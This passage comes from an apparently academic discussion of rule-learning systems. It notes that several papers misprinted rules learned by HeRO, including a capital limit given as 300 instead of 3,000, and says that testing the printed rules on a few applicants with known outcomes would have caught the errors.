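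Careful readers can miss errors even in short rules. Johnston and Governatori apparently overlooked the error in their printed distance rule. Možina and colleagues printed a different incorrect version and said that HeRO had "correctly identified the rule for outpatients". They also gave the capital limit as 300 instead of 3,000. These are probably copying errors rather than faults in what HeRO learned. Applying the printed rules to a few applicants with known outcomes would have revealed them.
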